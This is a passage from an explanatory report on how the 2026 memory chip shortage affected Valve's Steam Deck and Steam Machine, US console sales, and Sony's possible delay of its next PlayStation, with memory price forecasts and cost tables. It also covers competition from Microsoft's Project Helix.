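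Demand then seems to have dropped. Williams (2026), in *Demand for Valve's Steam Deck has reportedly collapsed*, relayed an outside estimate that sales had fallen by 82% and blamed the higher price. The figure is uncertain because Valve doesn't publish sales, and being out of stock for part of the year would have reduced sales at any price. Still, a price increase of nearly half is a good reason for people to stop buying an ageing handheld. If the estimate is roughly right, the Steam Deck went through a shortage, a price increase and a fall in demand within about six months.

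### Was the Steam Machine delayed?

The Steam Machine is a small PC for the living room, with 16 gigabytes of DDR5 and another 8 gigabytes of memory for its graphics chip. Valve announced it in November 2025 and planned to ship it in early 2026. In February, the company said it had to revisit its schedule and price because of the "limited availability and growing prices" of memory and storage, according to Gematsu's *Steam Machine, Steam Frame, and Steam Controller update* (2026). It still aimed to ship in the first half of the year. In a later post, Valve said only "this year", according to Wccftech's *Valve’s Steam Machine/Frame/Controller Are Now Targeting “This Year” Instead of H1 2026*.

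The Steam Machine arrived later than Valve had planned, and Valve named memory and storage as the reason. Hayton (2026), in *Yes, the Steam Machine will arrive later than expected*, preferred to call the February post a "heads up", which is fair in that Valve had never announced an exact release date. Valve opened reservations in June. According to Wilson, in *Valve gives an update on Steam Machine waitlist and reservations*, it expected in July to need until the end of the year to get through the queue.

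Valve's June announcement contains the clearest statement from any of these companies that it couldn't get parts. OSNews' *Valve opens Steam Machine waitlist* quotes Valve as saying that at times it could not source some components "at all, at any price", and that this was the biggest limit on the number of machines ready for launch. Valve didn't name those components there, but it had just said that RAM and storage prices had changed the most.

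In PC Gamer's *Valve wasn't sure it was gonna have any Steam Machines to sell*, two Valve engineers made the shortfall sound smaller. Pierre-Loup Griffais said that things had "looked really dire" at the start of 2026, when Valve wasn't sure it would have any machines to sell, but that by June the stock was only "a little bit less" than it would have been without the crisis. Yazan Aldehayyat added that having enough units on the first day is nearly impossible even in good times. Some of the queue was therefore the ordinary rush for a new product, though the shortage clearly delayed Valve by several months.

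The cheapest Steam Machine launched at $1,049 and the 2-terabyte version at $1,349, according to Tom's Hardware's *Valve opens Steam Machine reservations*. Valve said its original price goal was "no longer viable" and that the new prices reflected what it had paid for parts over the previous six months. Like Sony and Microsoft, Valve earns money from games, but it chose not to use its income from Steam to subsidize the hardware.

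By 19 November, Valve had filled every reservation for the 512-gigabyte Steam Machine and put it on open sale (Lilly, 2026, *512GB Steam Machine Is Finally In Stock*). It had closed the waitlist for the 2-terabyte version because more people were on it than Valve had units for. Valve will build more of them, but fewer than it had planned, according to Output Lag's *Steam Machine 2TB waitlist closes* (2026). Each 2-terabyte machine needs as much flash as four 512-gigabyte ones, so it makes sense for Valve to limit that version first.

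GamesRadar+'s *Valve says "memory and storage costs" are so bad* quotes Valve as saying it didn't yet know how many more machines it could build or what they would cost. Valve expects to say more in January. The contract price of one common flash chip fell in the month Valve made this statement. Valve evidently hadn't benefited, perhaps because it buys other kinds of flash or because its contracts lag behind the market.

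### US sales in July

US console hardware sales in July 2026 were the lowest for any July since 2020. Price increases may explain only part of this, because Sony was the only one of the three big console makers that had raised its US prices that year by then. Microsoft and Nintendo had announced increases but not yet applied them, so Americans who wanted an Xbox or a Switch 2 had a good reason to buy in July.

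Age probably explains part of the weakness. In July 2020 the PlayStation 4 and Xbox One were almost seven years old, and their successors were four months away. In July 2026 the PlayStation 5 and the current Xbox consoles were more than five and a half years old, and most people who wanted one already had it. The Switch 2 was the only new machine from the big three console makers, and it was past its launch rush.

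Prices had also risen before memory became the main problem. A Series X cost $649.99 in July 2026, $150 more than at its launch in 2020. Microsoft made all of that increase in 2025, and Windows Central attributes it largely to tariffs. A PlayStation 5 with a disc drive also cost $150 more than before August 2025, but Sony added $100 of that in April 2026. Memory can therefore explain most of the recent rise in the PlayStation's price, but little or none of the rise in the Xbox's price by July.

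## How strong is the evidence that the next PlayStation will be delayed?

There is reasonable evidence that Sony considered delaying its next PlayStation until 2028 or 2029, but none that it decided to. Sony had never announced a launch date, so nobody outside the company can say how long a delay would be, or whether a 2028 launch would count as one. Sony's statements later in 2026 make a 2027 launch look unlikely, though still possible.

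### What Bloomberg reported

The claim comes from a few sentences in Mochizuki's mid-February Bloomberg article on the memory shortage. The article, quoted in PC Gamer's *Bloomberg claims rampant AI demand for memory is forcing Sony to consider*, reported that Sony was "considering pushing back the debut" of the console to 2028 or even 2029, "according to people familiar with the company's thinking". According to Push Square, Bloomberg added that this would be "a major upset to a carefully orchestrated strategy" for keeping players engaged between consoles. Sony didn't respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, which is weak evidence either way because companies rarely discuss unannounced products.

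"People familiar with the company's thinking" could be Sony managers, or employees of a chip supplier or games studio that Sony keeps informed. Bloomberg presumably knows who they are and checked that they were in a position to know, so its report is good evidence that people at Sony discussed a later launch. It doesn't show how seriously they took the idea or what would make them choose it.

Memory prices were soaring, and any company planning a console would have worked out how that affected its costs, so it would have been odd if Sony hadn't considered a delay. The report that it did is therefore easy to believe, but it adds less information than the headlines suggested. It would also be hard to disprove, because even if the console comes out in 2027, Sony may have considered a delay and rejected it.

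Some coverage made a delay sound more certain than "considering" implies. According to ScreenHub's *Sony’s PS6*, Sony was "now reportedly planning to delay" the console. Insider Gaming's *PS6 May Be Released As Late As 2029* first said that Sony was considering a delay, but a few lines later that memory prices "will delay" the console.

Insider Gaming claims to have reported the story first and says Bloomberg "corroborated" it. Push Square also mentions late-2025 reports of a delay. Two newsrooms with separate sources would be stronger evidence than one, but their sources may overlap, and Bloomberg confirmed only that Sony was considering a delay. In January, an analyst at MST Financial predicted a longer wait than many expected, but that was a forecast, not information from Sony. Most of the February articles repeat Bloomberg's sentence, so they aren't further evidence.

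### Delayed from when?

"Pushing back" implies that Sony had an earlier date in mind, but the sentences other sites quote from Bloomberg don't give one. Most of the coverage assumed 2027, but sites gave different sources for that date. Neowin's *PlayStation 6 may slip to 2029 as Sony battles RAM shortage* credits it to sources close to Sony, while ScreenHub credits analysts who spoke to Bloomberg. Both summarise the same Bloomberg article, so at least one of them may have misread it. Notebookcheck refers only to "earlier expectations" of a launch in late 2027, and Push Square calls 2027 a rumour.

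Sony itself had been much vaguer. In 2025 it said the console would arrive "in a few years", according to Overclock3D's *Sony “considering” PlayStation 6 delay to 2028 or 2029*.

Anyone could also arrive at 2027 by looking at when Sony launched its earlier consoles:

| Console | First on sale | Time since the previous console |
|---|---|---|
| PlayStation | December 1994 | |
| PlayStation 2 | March 2000 | 5 years 3 months |
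| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | 6 years 8 months |
| PlayStation 4 | November 2013 | 7 years |
| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | 7 years |
| Next PlayStation, if November 2027 | | 7 years |
| Next PlayStation, if November 2028 | | 8 years |
| Next PlayStation, if November 2029 | | 9 years |

Some analysts and leakers may have had better information than this. But they could all have been extending the same pattern, so the number who expected 2027 doesn't show that Sony had planned a release that year.

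Microsoft's plans may have reinforced the expectation. Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, which supplies the main chips for both Microsoft's and Sony's consoles, had recently said that AMD could support the launch of a new Xbox in 2027, according to Kicevski in *Sony may delay PlayStation 6 to 2028 or 2029*. Her remark was about when a chip could be ready for Microsoft's console, so it isn't evidence of Sony's timetable.

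Sony has not confirmed an original launch date, so the possible delay ranges from nothing to about two years. If Sony moved the launch from November 2027 to March 2028, it would miss one Christmas season, and if it moved the launch to November 2029, it would miss two. If Sony had been aiming for 2028 all along, a launch that year would be on time.

### A longer life for the PlayStation 5

Several articles supported Bloomberg's report by citing a remark by Lin Tao, Sony's chief financial officer, that the PlayStation 5 was "only in the middle of the journey". Kicevski presents the remark as a sign that the current generation may last longer than earlier ones. Simulation Daily's *Sony* traces it to the earnings call for July to September 2025, which Sony held that November, three months before Bloomberg's article.

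The remark is weaker evidence of a delay than it looks. Tao's example was the PlayStation 4, which many people were still using more than a decade after its 2013 launch, even though Sony had replaced it after seven years. Tao therefore seems to have meant "journey" as the time people spend using a console, rather than the time Sony waits before launching the next one. The PlayStation 5 was five years old at the time. If it was exactly halfway through its life, it would stay in use until about 2030, which is compatible with a successor in 2027, 2028 or 2029.

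Tao also didn't cite memory prices in that answer. They were already rising steeply, so she could have had them in mind, but the explanation she gave was about players.

On Sony's earnings call on 5 February 2026, less than two weeks before Bloomberg's report, someone asked how memory prices would affect both the PlayStation 5 and future hardware. In the Chinese summary published with Statementdog's *索尼 (SONY) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, the answer covers only the PlayStation 5. That omission is equally consistent with Sony reconsidering the next console's launch date and with Sony having a settled plan.

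### What Totoki said in August

The clearest statement about timing came from Totoki, who told the Wall Street Journal in August that Sony had not yet decided when to launch the console. *When Is The PS6 Coming Out?* (Gach, 2026) reported the interview on 17 August. The headline of Wccftech's article on the January–March results that Sony published in May had already called the launch timing undecided. *Sony CEO Hiroki Totoki Reveals PlayStation 6 Still Doesn't Have A Release* (Parreno, 2026) reported that Totoki had also told investors on an earlier earnings call that Sony was still weighing the effect of the memory shortage on its decision.

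Totoki's statement is better evidence than Bloomberg's report in one respect, because he spoke on the record and runs the company. It also supports the report's main claim, because if Sony was weighing the memory shortage before choosing a date, a later launch must have been one of the options.

But Totoki's answer contradicts the stronger versions of the story. If Sony hadn't chosen a date by August, it can't have settled on 2028 or 2029 in February, unless it later changed its mind. He might have said "undecided" even if Sony had chosen a date, though, because revealing it would lead some customers to put off buying a PlayStation 5 and would tell Microsoft when to expect a competitor.

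TechRadar's *'We cannot survive in this landscape'* took its headline from another of Totoki's remarks, that Sony needed "to take some action" or it could not survive, and the headline connects this to the memory shortage. "Some action" could mean launching later, but also signing longer supply contracts, charging more or changing the console's design. The remark shows that Totoki considered the problem serious, but not which solution he preferred.

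### What Tao said in November

On 5 November, Tao told investors that research and development for the next console was "progressing as scheduled" and that "the development itself is on schedule", according to GamesRadar+'s *PS6 development is "progressing as scheduled," Sony assures*. She gave no launch date or price. The slides for the call, Sony's *Q2 FY2026 Consolidated Financial Results* (2026), don't mention the next console among the factors affecting the games business.

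Tao also said there would be investment in the new platform from the next fiscal year onward, which starts in April 2027. The headline of Output Lag's *Sony confirms PS6 is on schedule* (2026) claimed that Sony would start spending on the console's development then. That can't be right, because a project that is on schedule has already cost money. The article itself notes that Sony's May forecast included more spending on a new platform in the current year. According to AlphaSense's *SONY GROUP CORPORATION Earnings*, a summary of the November call, Sony expected this investment to have a larger effect in the second half of the year.

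The most likely explanation is that Sony is paying for design work now and will start paying for more expensive preparations, such as factory equipment, parts and marketing, in 2027. This is a guess, because Tao didn't break the spending down. *PS6 Development on Track, Sony Making 'Solid Progress' Towards Next-Gen* (Croft, 2026) reports her saying that Sony had to think about "how rationally we can invest", which suggests that it hadn't decided how much to spend or when.

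The strongest evidence from Sony itself that the launch will come after March 2028 is in her prepared remarks. She said that in the fiscal year from April 2027 to March 2028, Sony intended "to make solid progress in preparing for the next generation platform". That would be a strange way to describe the year if Sony expected to have the console in shops by Christmas 2027.

The evidence is still only one phrase. Tao wouldn't have revealed a 2027 launch in passing on an earnings call, so she might have chosen cautious wording even if one was planned. The spending she described would also fit a launch in late 2027, since a company has to pay for factory equipment and the first consoles some months before it can sell any.

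Sony's memory purchases don't settle whether the next PlayStation will be delayed either. According to AlphaSense, Sony had agreed with suppliers on the quantities of memory it needed for the hardware it expected to sell in the year to March 2028. If that hardware included a new console, Sony would probably need a different type of memory for it. According to a leak relayed by Overclock3D, the next home console will use GDDR7, the generation after the GDDR6 in the PlayStation 5. But AlphaSense's summary doesn't mention types of memory, and Output Lag discusses the agreement only in connection with current consoles.

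Sony's past announcements are another rough guide. In October 2019, it said the PlayStation 5 would go on sale for Christmas 2020, about 13 months before its launch. With the same notice, it would have announced a November 2027 launch by October 2026. But it unveiled the PlayStation 4 in February 2013, only nine months before launch. On that timetable, Sony could wait until February 2027 to announce a console for that November.

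### How development can be on schedule without a launch date

A console can be finished on time and still go on sale later than its designers expected, because Sony decides on development and launch separately. Development means designing the main chip, testing prototypes, writing the system software and giving studios early machines to make games with. This takes years, and much of it has to happen in a fixed order. For example, the chip's designers have to choose the type of memory early.

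Sony doesn't have to commit to a launch date until it orders parts in bulk and books factory time, several months before the console goes on sale. By then it also needs a rough idea of the console's price, which depends on what memory will cost over the following year or more. The main reason to wait is that memory may get cheaper, so Sony has less reason to delay if it expects memory to stay expensive.

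Sony would therefore have good reason to keep developing the console while it watched the memory market. A finished design lets it launch early if prices fall, and costs relatively little to keep for a few months if they don't. Stopping work would save some money but remove the option of an early launch. Croft's article links to a rumour from September that the hardware was already complete. If that is true, the remaining decisions are mostly about production, price and timing, and expensive memory makes those difficult.

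Tao's statement that development was "on schedule" also shows only that it hadn't fallen behind Sony's current plan, which may not be the original one. If Sony had planned to launch in November 2027 and moved the date to November 2028 at the beginning of 2026, its engineers would have received new deadlines, and by November 2026 Tao could truthfully have said that they were meeting them.

For the same reason, the articles that treated her statement as good news for players hoping for an early launch read too much into it. If she described the project accurately, her statement rules out an engineering problem as the cause of any delay. But Bloomberg reported a problem in the memory market, which Sony's engineers can't solve by staying on schedule.

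### Which accounts fit the evidence

The best explanation is that Sony had a provisional launch date, reconsidered it because of the memory shortage, and kept developing the console without committing to a new date. This agrees with Bloomberg's wording, Totoki's answer in August and Tao's in November. The provisional date was probably 2027, given the seven-year pattern and the number of people who expected it, but no document or named source has confirmed that.

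The evidence doesn't establish a delay to 2028 or 2029, though some headlines present one as settled. It also doesn't show that Tao denied Bloomberg's report in November, because she was talking about the console's development and Bloomberg's sources were talking about its launch. Sony's statements clearly contradict only the claim that it has stopped or suspended work on the console.

It is harder to say whether the cost of memory or its availability worried Sony, because Kicevski's summary of Bloomberg's report mentions both for components. By November, Sony had agreed on the quantities it needed for the following fiscal year, so price may have become the greater concern. But a new console needs far more memory in its first year than an ageing one, and an agreement that covers the PlayStation 5 might not be enough for both consoles.

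Sony's forecast for the year to March 2028 should make it clearer whether the next PlayStation will launch in 2027. Sony published this year's forecast in May 2026, so the next should come around May 2027. A console launch during the forecast year would normally mean higher hardware sales and much higher costs. If the forecast shows neither, a 2027 launch will be very unlikely.

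## Would waiting make the next PlayStation cheaper to build?

Waiting would probably make the next PlayStation cheaper to build, but a one-year wait might not save much. In late November 2026, TrendForce expected DRAM contract prices to level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from early 2028, so a console launched for Christmas 2028 would benefit from only a few months of falling prices. Samsung and Micron expect the shortage to last through 2028. A launch in 2029 could save more, but few forecasts cover that year.

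### What the memory might cost

Sony has published no specifications for the next PlayStation. *Report suggests Sony could push PS6 launch to 2029* (Haddi, 2026) relays a leak that gives the console 30 gigabytes of GDDR7, 14 more than the PlayStation 5 has. The table shows what 24 and 32 gigabytes would cost at four prices. The first three are round numbers chosen for illustration. The last is roughly what large buyers paid for DDR5 in October 2026, when a 2-gigabyte chip cost about $52.

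| Price per gigabyte | 24 GB | 32 GB | Saved by choosing 24 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $120 | $160 | $40 |
| $10 | $240 | $320 | $80 |
| $15 | $360 | $480 | $120 |
| $26 (DDR5, October 2026) | $624 | $832 | $208 |

Sony may pay well under $26, because GDDR7 has its own price and big customers negotiate long contracts. Still, the last row makes it easier to believe a rumour from the summer, reported in TechSpot's *Sony still hasn't decided when the PlayStation 6 will launch*, that the cost of the console's parts was approaching $1,000.

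With 32 gigabytes of memory in each console, every extra $5 per gigabyte adds $160 to the cost to build it. Over ten million consoles, that comes to $1.6 billion, more than 5% of the annual sales of Sony's games business.

### Sony's options

Sony could launch in late 2027 and charge enough to cover its costs. The console might survive a price of $1,000 or more, though Sammy Barker predicted in Push Square's *Worrying News for PS6, as Memory Prices Tipped to Double* (2026) that such a price would kill it. Sony already sells the PS5 Pro for $900, enthusiasts tend to pay full price at launch, and Sony could cut the price once memory got cheaper. But few people would own the console in its first years, so most studios would keep making games that also run on the PlayStation 5. Those games would have to work in 16 gigabytes of memory, so early buyers would benefit little from the extra 14 or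 so they had paid for.

Launching at a loss would put more consoles in players' homes and give studios a reason to make games just for the new machine, but Sony would have to recover the loss through game sales. If it keeps 30% of a $70 game, a player has to buy about eight games for it to recover a $160 loss. Sony has told investors that it doesn't intend to sell hardware at significant losses. It might accept a loss that it expected to shrink within a year, as memory prices fell. If prices stayed high until 2029, it would lose the same amount on every console for two years.

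Cutting the memory to 24 gigabytes would save money immediately, but developers would have to fit their games into that amount for the console's whole life, perhaps seven years or more, because of a price spike that may last two or three. It may also be too late for the change, since TechSpot reports that Sony has locked the specifications, and the main chip limits which amounts are practical. If Sony reaches 30 gigabytes with ten 3-gigabyte chips, for example, it could get 20 by switching to 2-gigabyte chips, but 24 would need a different number of chips and probably a redesign.

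Sony's remaining option is to wait, which would lower its memory costs only if memory were cheaper at the later launch than at the earlier one. Studios could keep selling games to nearly 100 million PlayStation 5 owners, but studios already making games for the new console would have to pay their staff for longer before those games earned anything.

### Forecasts for 2027 to 2029

The table lists forecasts published since June 2026. Samsung's forecast comes from Chen (2026), *Samsung*, and Micron's comes from Swain (2026), *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*. Herbst (2026), *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, reports the forecast from the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese company that sells memory modules. The forecast from Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy, comes from Chiang (2026), *Sigmaintell*, and Counterpoint's comes from EconoTimes. GeekRadar's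 *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) summarises TrendForce's latest outlook.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 25 June | console memory and storage prices double again by autumn 2027 | was announcing a price rise |
| Samsung | 30 July | shortage worse in 2027 than in 2026, lasting through 2028 | sells memory |
| Sigmaintell | September | supply gap narrows significantly in 2027; market may shrink in 2029 | sells research |
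| Micron | 1 October | squeeze tightens through 2028 | sells memory |
| Team Group | November | worst of the shortage lasts until mid-2027; balance unlikely before late 2028 | sells memory |
| Counterpoint | 18 November | DRAM prices stabilise around mid-2027 | sells research |
| TrendForce | 27 November | DRAM prices may be flat in late 2027, then fall from early 2028 | sells research |

The companies that sell memory expect the longest shortage, and they gain if customers believe them. Samsung is moving 60–70% of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements, and a buyer who fears a shortage in 2028 is more likely to sign one. A lot of money depends on how long prices stay high. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) put the three biggest makers' expected operating income from DRAM at about $1.7 trillion for 2026 to 2028. But these companies also know their own factories and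 order books better than any outsider. Micron said in October that it had already committed most of its supply for the following year.

*Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) compares TrendForce's forecast with the makers' claims. For 2027 they disagree less than the headline suggests, because TrendForce also expects DRAM to stay scarce all year. TrendForce thinks prices could level off anyway because PC and phone makers have little room left to absorb increases, according to *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (すまほん!!, 2026), a Japanese report on the same forecasts.

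They disagree about 2028. TrendForce expects server shipments to grow more slowly that year while memory supply keeps growing, and it expects prices for every type of DRAM to fall from the first quarter. Goldman Sachs seems to be somewhere in between. 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) links to an article on the bank's view that 2027 could be the tightest year for DRAM in fifteen years, but that 2028 calls for caution.

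Microsoft's forecast now looks too high for the market as a whole. Push Square's headline says "by End of 2027", but the Microsoft post it quotes says "by the fall of 2027". TrendForce's quarterly forecasts, compounded, imply that conventional DRAM prices will be 34–78% higher at the end of 2027 than in the second quarter of 2026, and TrendForce expects flash to get cheaper during 2027. Microsoft also had a reason to stress future increases, since it was justifying a price rise. Its own costs could still double if old low-price contracts run out.

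TrendForce has no obvious reason to skew its forecasts in either direction, because both buyers and sellers of memory use its research. But its forecasts change quickly. *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026), published on 30 July, forecast that the DRAM shortage would get worse in 2027 and prices would keep rising. Four months later, TrendForce expected the increases to fade.

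Chinese cloud companies had cut their planned purchases of server memory outside long-term contracts. North American companies bought that memory instead, so demand barely fell, but memory buyers and server makers had become more cautious. According to すまほん!!, they were worried about the effect of the US midterm elections on data-centre building, whether Nvidia would keep helping smaller cloud companies with financing, and new US export controls on AI chips.

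TrendForce also published a more pessimistic scenario for memory makers, which would help Sony. If server makers cut their orders further and the whole supply chain starts using up its stocks, DRAM prices would begin to fall in the last quarter of 2027 and drop faster in 2028.

Storage is a weaker reason to wait. TrendForce expects flash contract prices to stay flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027, and supply to grow 25–30% over the year. A console launched in late 2027 would already benefit from that.

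### New factories

New memory factories should start adding supply in late 2027, but most of it will come in 2028. According to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026), Samsung, SK hynix and Micron were bringing new factories into use in July 2026. Micron was also buying a factory in Tongluo, Taiwan, from the chipmaker PSMC. In January, TrendForce expected that factory to increase the DRAM supply in 2027.

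A new factory's chips reach customers months after it opens, because the owner still has to install equipment and secure raw materials, and each wafer then takes months to process. In its July outlook, TrendForce therefore expected production at the sites opening in 2027 to pick up only in the second half of that year and to make a substantial difference only in 2028. Some of the new capacity will go to HBM instead of the types of memory that consoles use.

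The same factories could eventually produce too much memory. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reported in July that a rally in memory makers' shares had stalled because investors feared oversupply. A glut would be the best outcome for a company that had waited. But makers can slow their expansion if they see a glut coming, and binding contracts could keep customers from benefiting. If Sony fixed its price in 2027 to secure enough GDDR7, it might still be paying that price when the market fell.

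### What a year or two might save

TrendForce doesn't forecast how far prices will fall in 2028, so the next table assumes they drop 5% or 10% every quarter from January 2028. It also assumes that prices are flat in the second half of 2027 and that Sony buys the memory for a November launch by the middle of the launch year. The savings are on 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with a November 2027 launch.

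| Launch | Quarterly fall | Total fall | Saving if memory cost $480 in 2027 | Saving if it cost $832 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2028 | 5% | 10% | $47 | $81 |
| November 2028 | 10% | 19% | $91 | $158 |
| November 2029 | 5% | 26% | $127 | $220 |
| November 2029 | 10% | 47% | $225 | $390 |

A one-year wait saves relatively little here because memory prices fall for only two quarters before Sony has to buy. A second year adds four more quarters of falling prices. Either delay would save money only on the consoles Sony would otherwise have sold before the delayed launch, since consoles built in 2029 would use memory bought at 2029 prices even if the launch were in 2027.

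Waiting could also make the console more expensive to build. If the shortage lasts through 2028 and memory prices rise by 3% a quarter from the middle of 2027, the 32 gigabytes of memory that cost $480 for a 2027 launch would cost $60 more a year later.

Prices are unlikely to return to early 2025 levels soon. The headline of TechRadar's *Ready for a return to 'pre-AI pricing' with RAM?* raises the possibility but cautions against expecting too much. By the end of 2026, conventional DRAM will cost 5 to 6.5 times what it did in the third quarter of 2025, so prices would have to fall by 80–85% to get back to that level. At 10% a quarter, that would take about four years or more. DRAM prices have sometimes fallen faster during gluts, but a sensible plan for a console wouldn't depend on that.

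Supply, as well as price, may give Sony a reason to wait. Ten million consoles with 32 gigabytes each would need as much DRAM as 20 million PlayStation 5s. If Team Group's chief executive is right that in 2027 "even money can't buy goods", Sony might struggle to get that much memory at any price it would accept. His company sells memory, so he has an interest in predicting a shortage, but Valve described the same problem with the Steam Machine.

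### What a delay would cost

A launch in November 2028 or 2029 would leave a gap of eight or nine years between consoles, compared with about seven at most in the past. Console makers like to launch just before Christmas, so if Sony waits for cheaper memory, the delay is likely to be a full year rather than a few months.

While Sony waited, its income from PlayStation 5 hardware would keep falling. GamesRadar+ reported in November that the console's sales were behind the PlayStation 4's at the same age, and Tao described the decline as expected at this stage. Income from games is much safer. *Grand Theft Auto VI*, which was due in November 2026, gives people a reason to buy a PlayStation 5 now, and GamesRadar+'s *The PS6 doesn't have a release date yet, Sony CEO says* suggests that talk of a successor could put some of them off. Sony would therefore lose only the extra sales a new console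 brings, and some of those would come later.

The console's hardware would also age during a delay. TechSpot reports that Sony and Microsoft are expected to use AMD's Zen 6 processor and RDNA 5 graphics designs. If Sony chose the hardware for a 2027 launch but released the console in 2029, it would be selling a two-year-old design, and PC owners could have bought something faster by then. Redesigning the chip would avoid that but take more money and time. Barker guesses that Sony has probably already booked factory time, which could be expensive to renegotiate.

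Some of the work would keep its value if Sony delayed the console. Engineers could use an extra year to improve the system software or reduce the cost of other parts, and studios could finish more games for launch. GamesRadar+ points out that many publishers have laid off staff and cancelled games, which makes it a bad time to ask them to support a new machine. A delay might help publishers too, if Sony gave them enough warning.

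### Project Helix

Sony's delay would be more dangerous if Microsoft launched first. Project Helix, the code name for the next Xbox, will also run PC games.

The latest reports point to a launch for the next Xbox later than 2027, the year many people had expected. *Xbox handheld for 2027, Project Helix for 2028* (Tuffcub, 2026) summarised a Fortune article about Xbox under its chief executive, Asha Sharma, on 20 October. *Microsoft's Next Xbox Could Cost $1,800 As Game Pass Gets Reworked* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Microsoft is aiming for the 2028 holiday season and that the console could cost between $1,200 and $1,800.

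Those prices are without subsidies (Gach, 2026, *Project Helix Xbox Consoles Could Reportedly Cost Between $1,200 And $1,800*). Microsoft could charge less by selling Helix at a loss. In June, Sharma said Helix would be expensive only "if we do not innovate" (Lowry, 2026, *Xbox CEO Asha Sharma wants to innovate*), but the October price range suggests that Microsoft hadn't yet found a cheap solution.

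If Helix arrives in late 2028, Sony could postpone its own console from 2027 to 2028 without giving Microsoft a head start. Waiting until 2029 would give Microsoft one Christmas alone with a new home console. That would matter less if Helix cost $1,200 or more, because it would probably sell mostly to enthusiasts, and many PlayStation owners would have little reason to leave behind the games they had already bought. Helix would be a much bigger threat at a subsidised price of $700.
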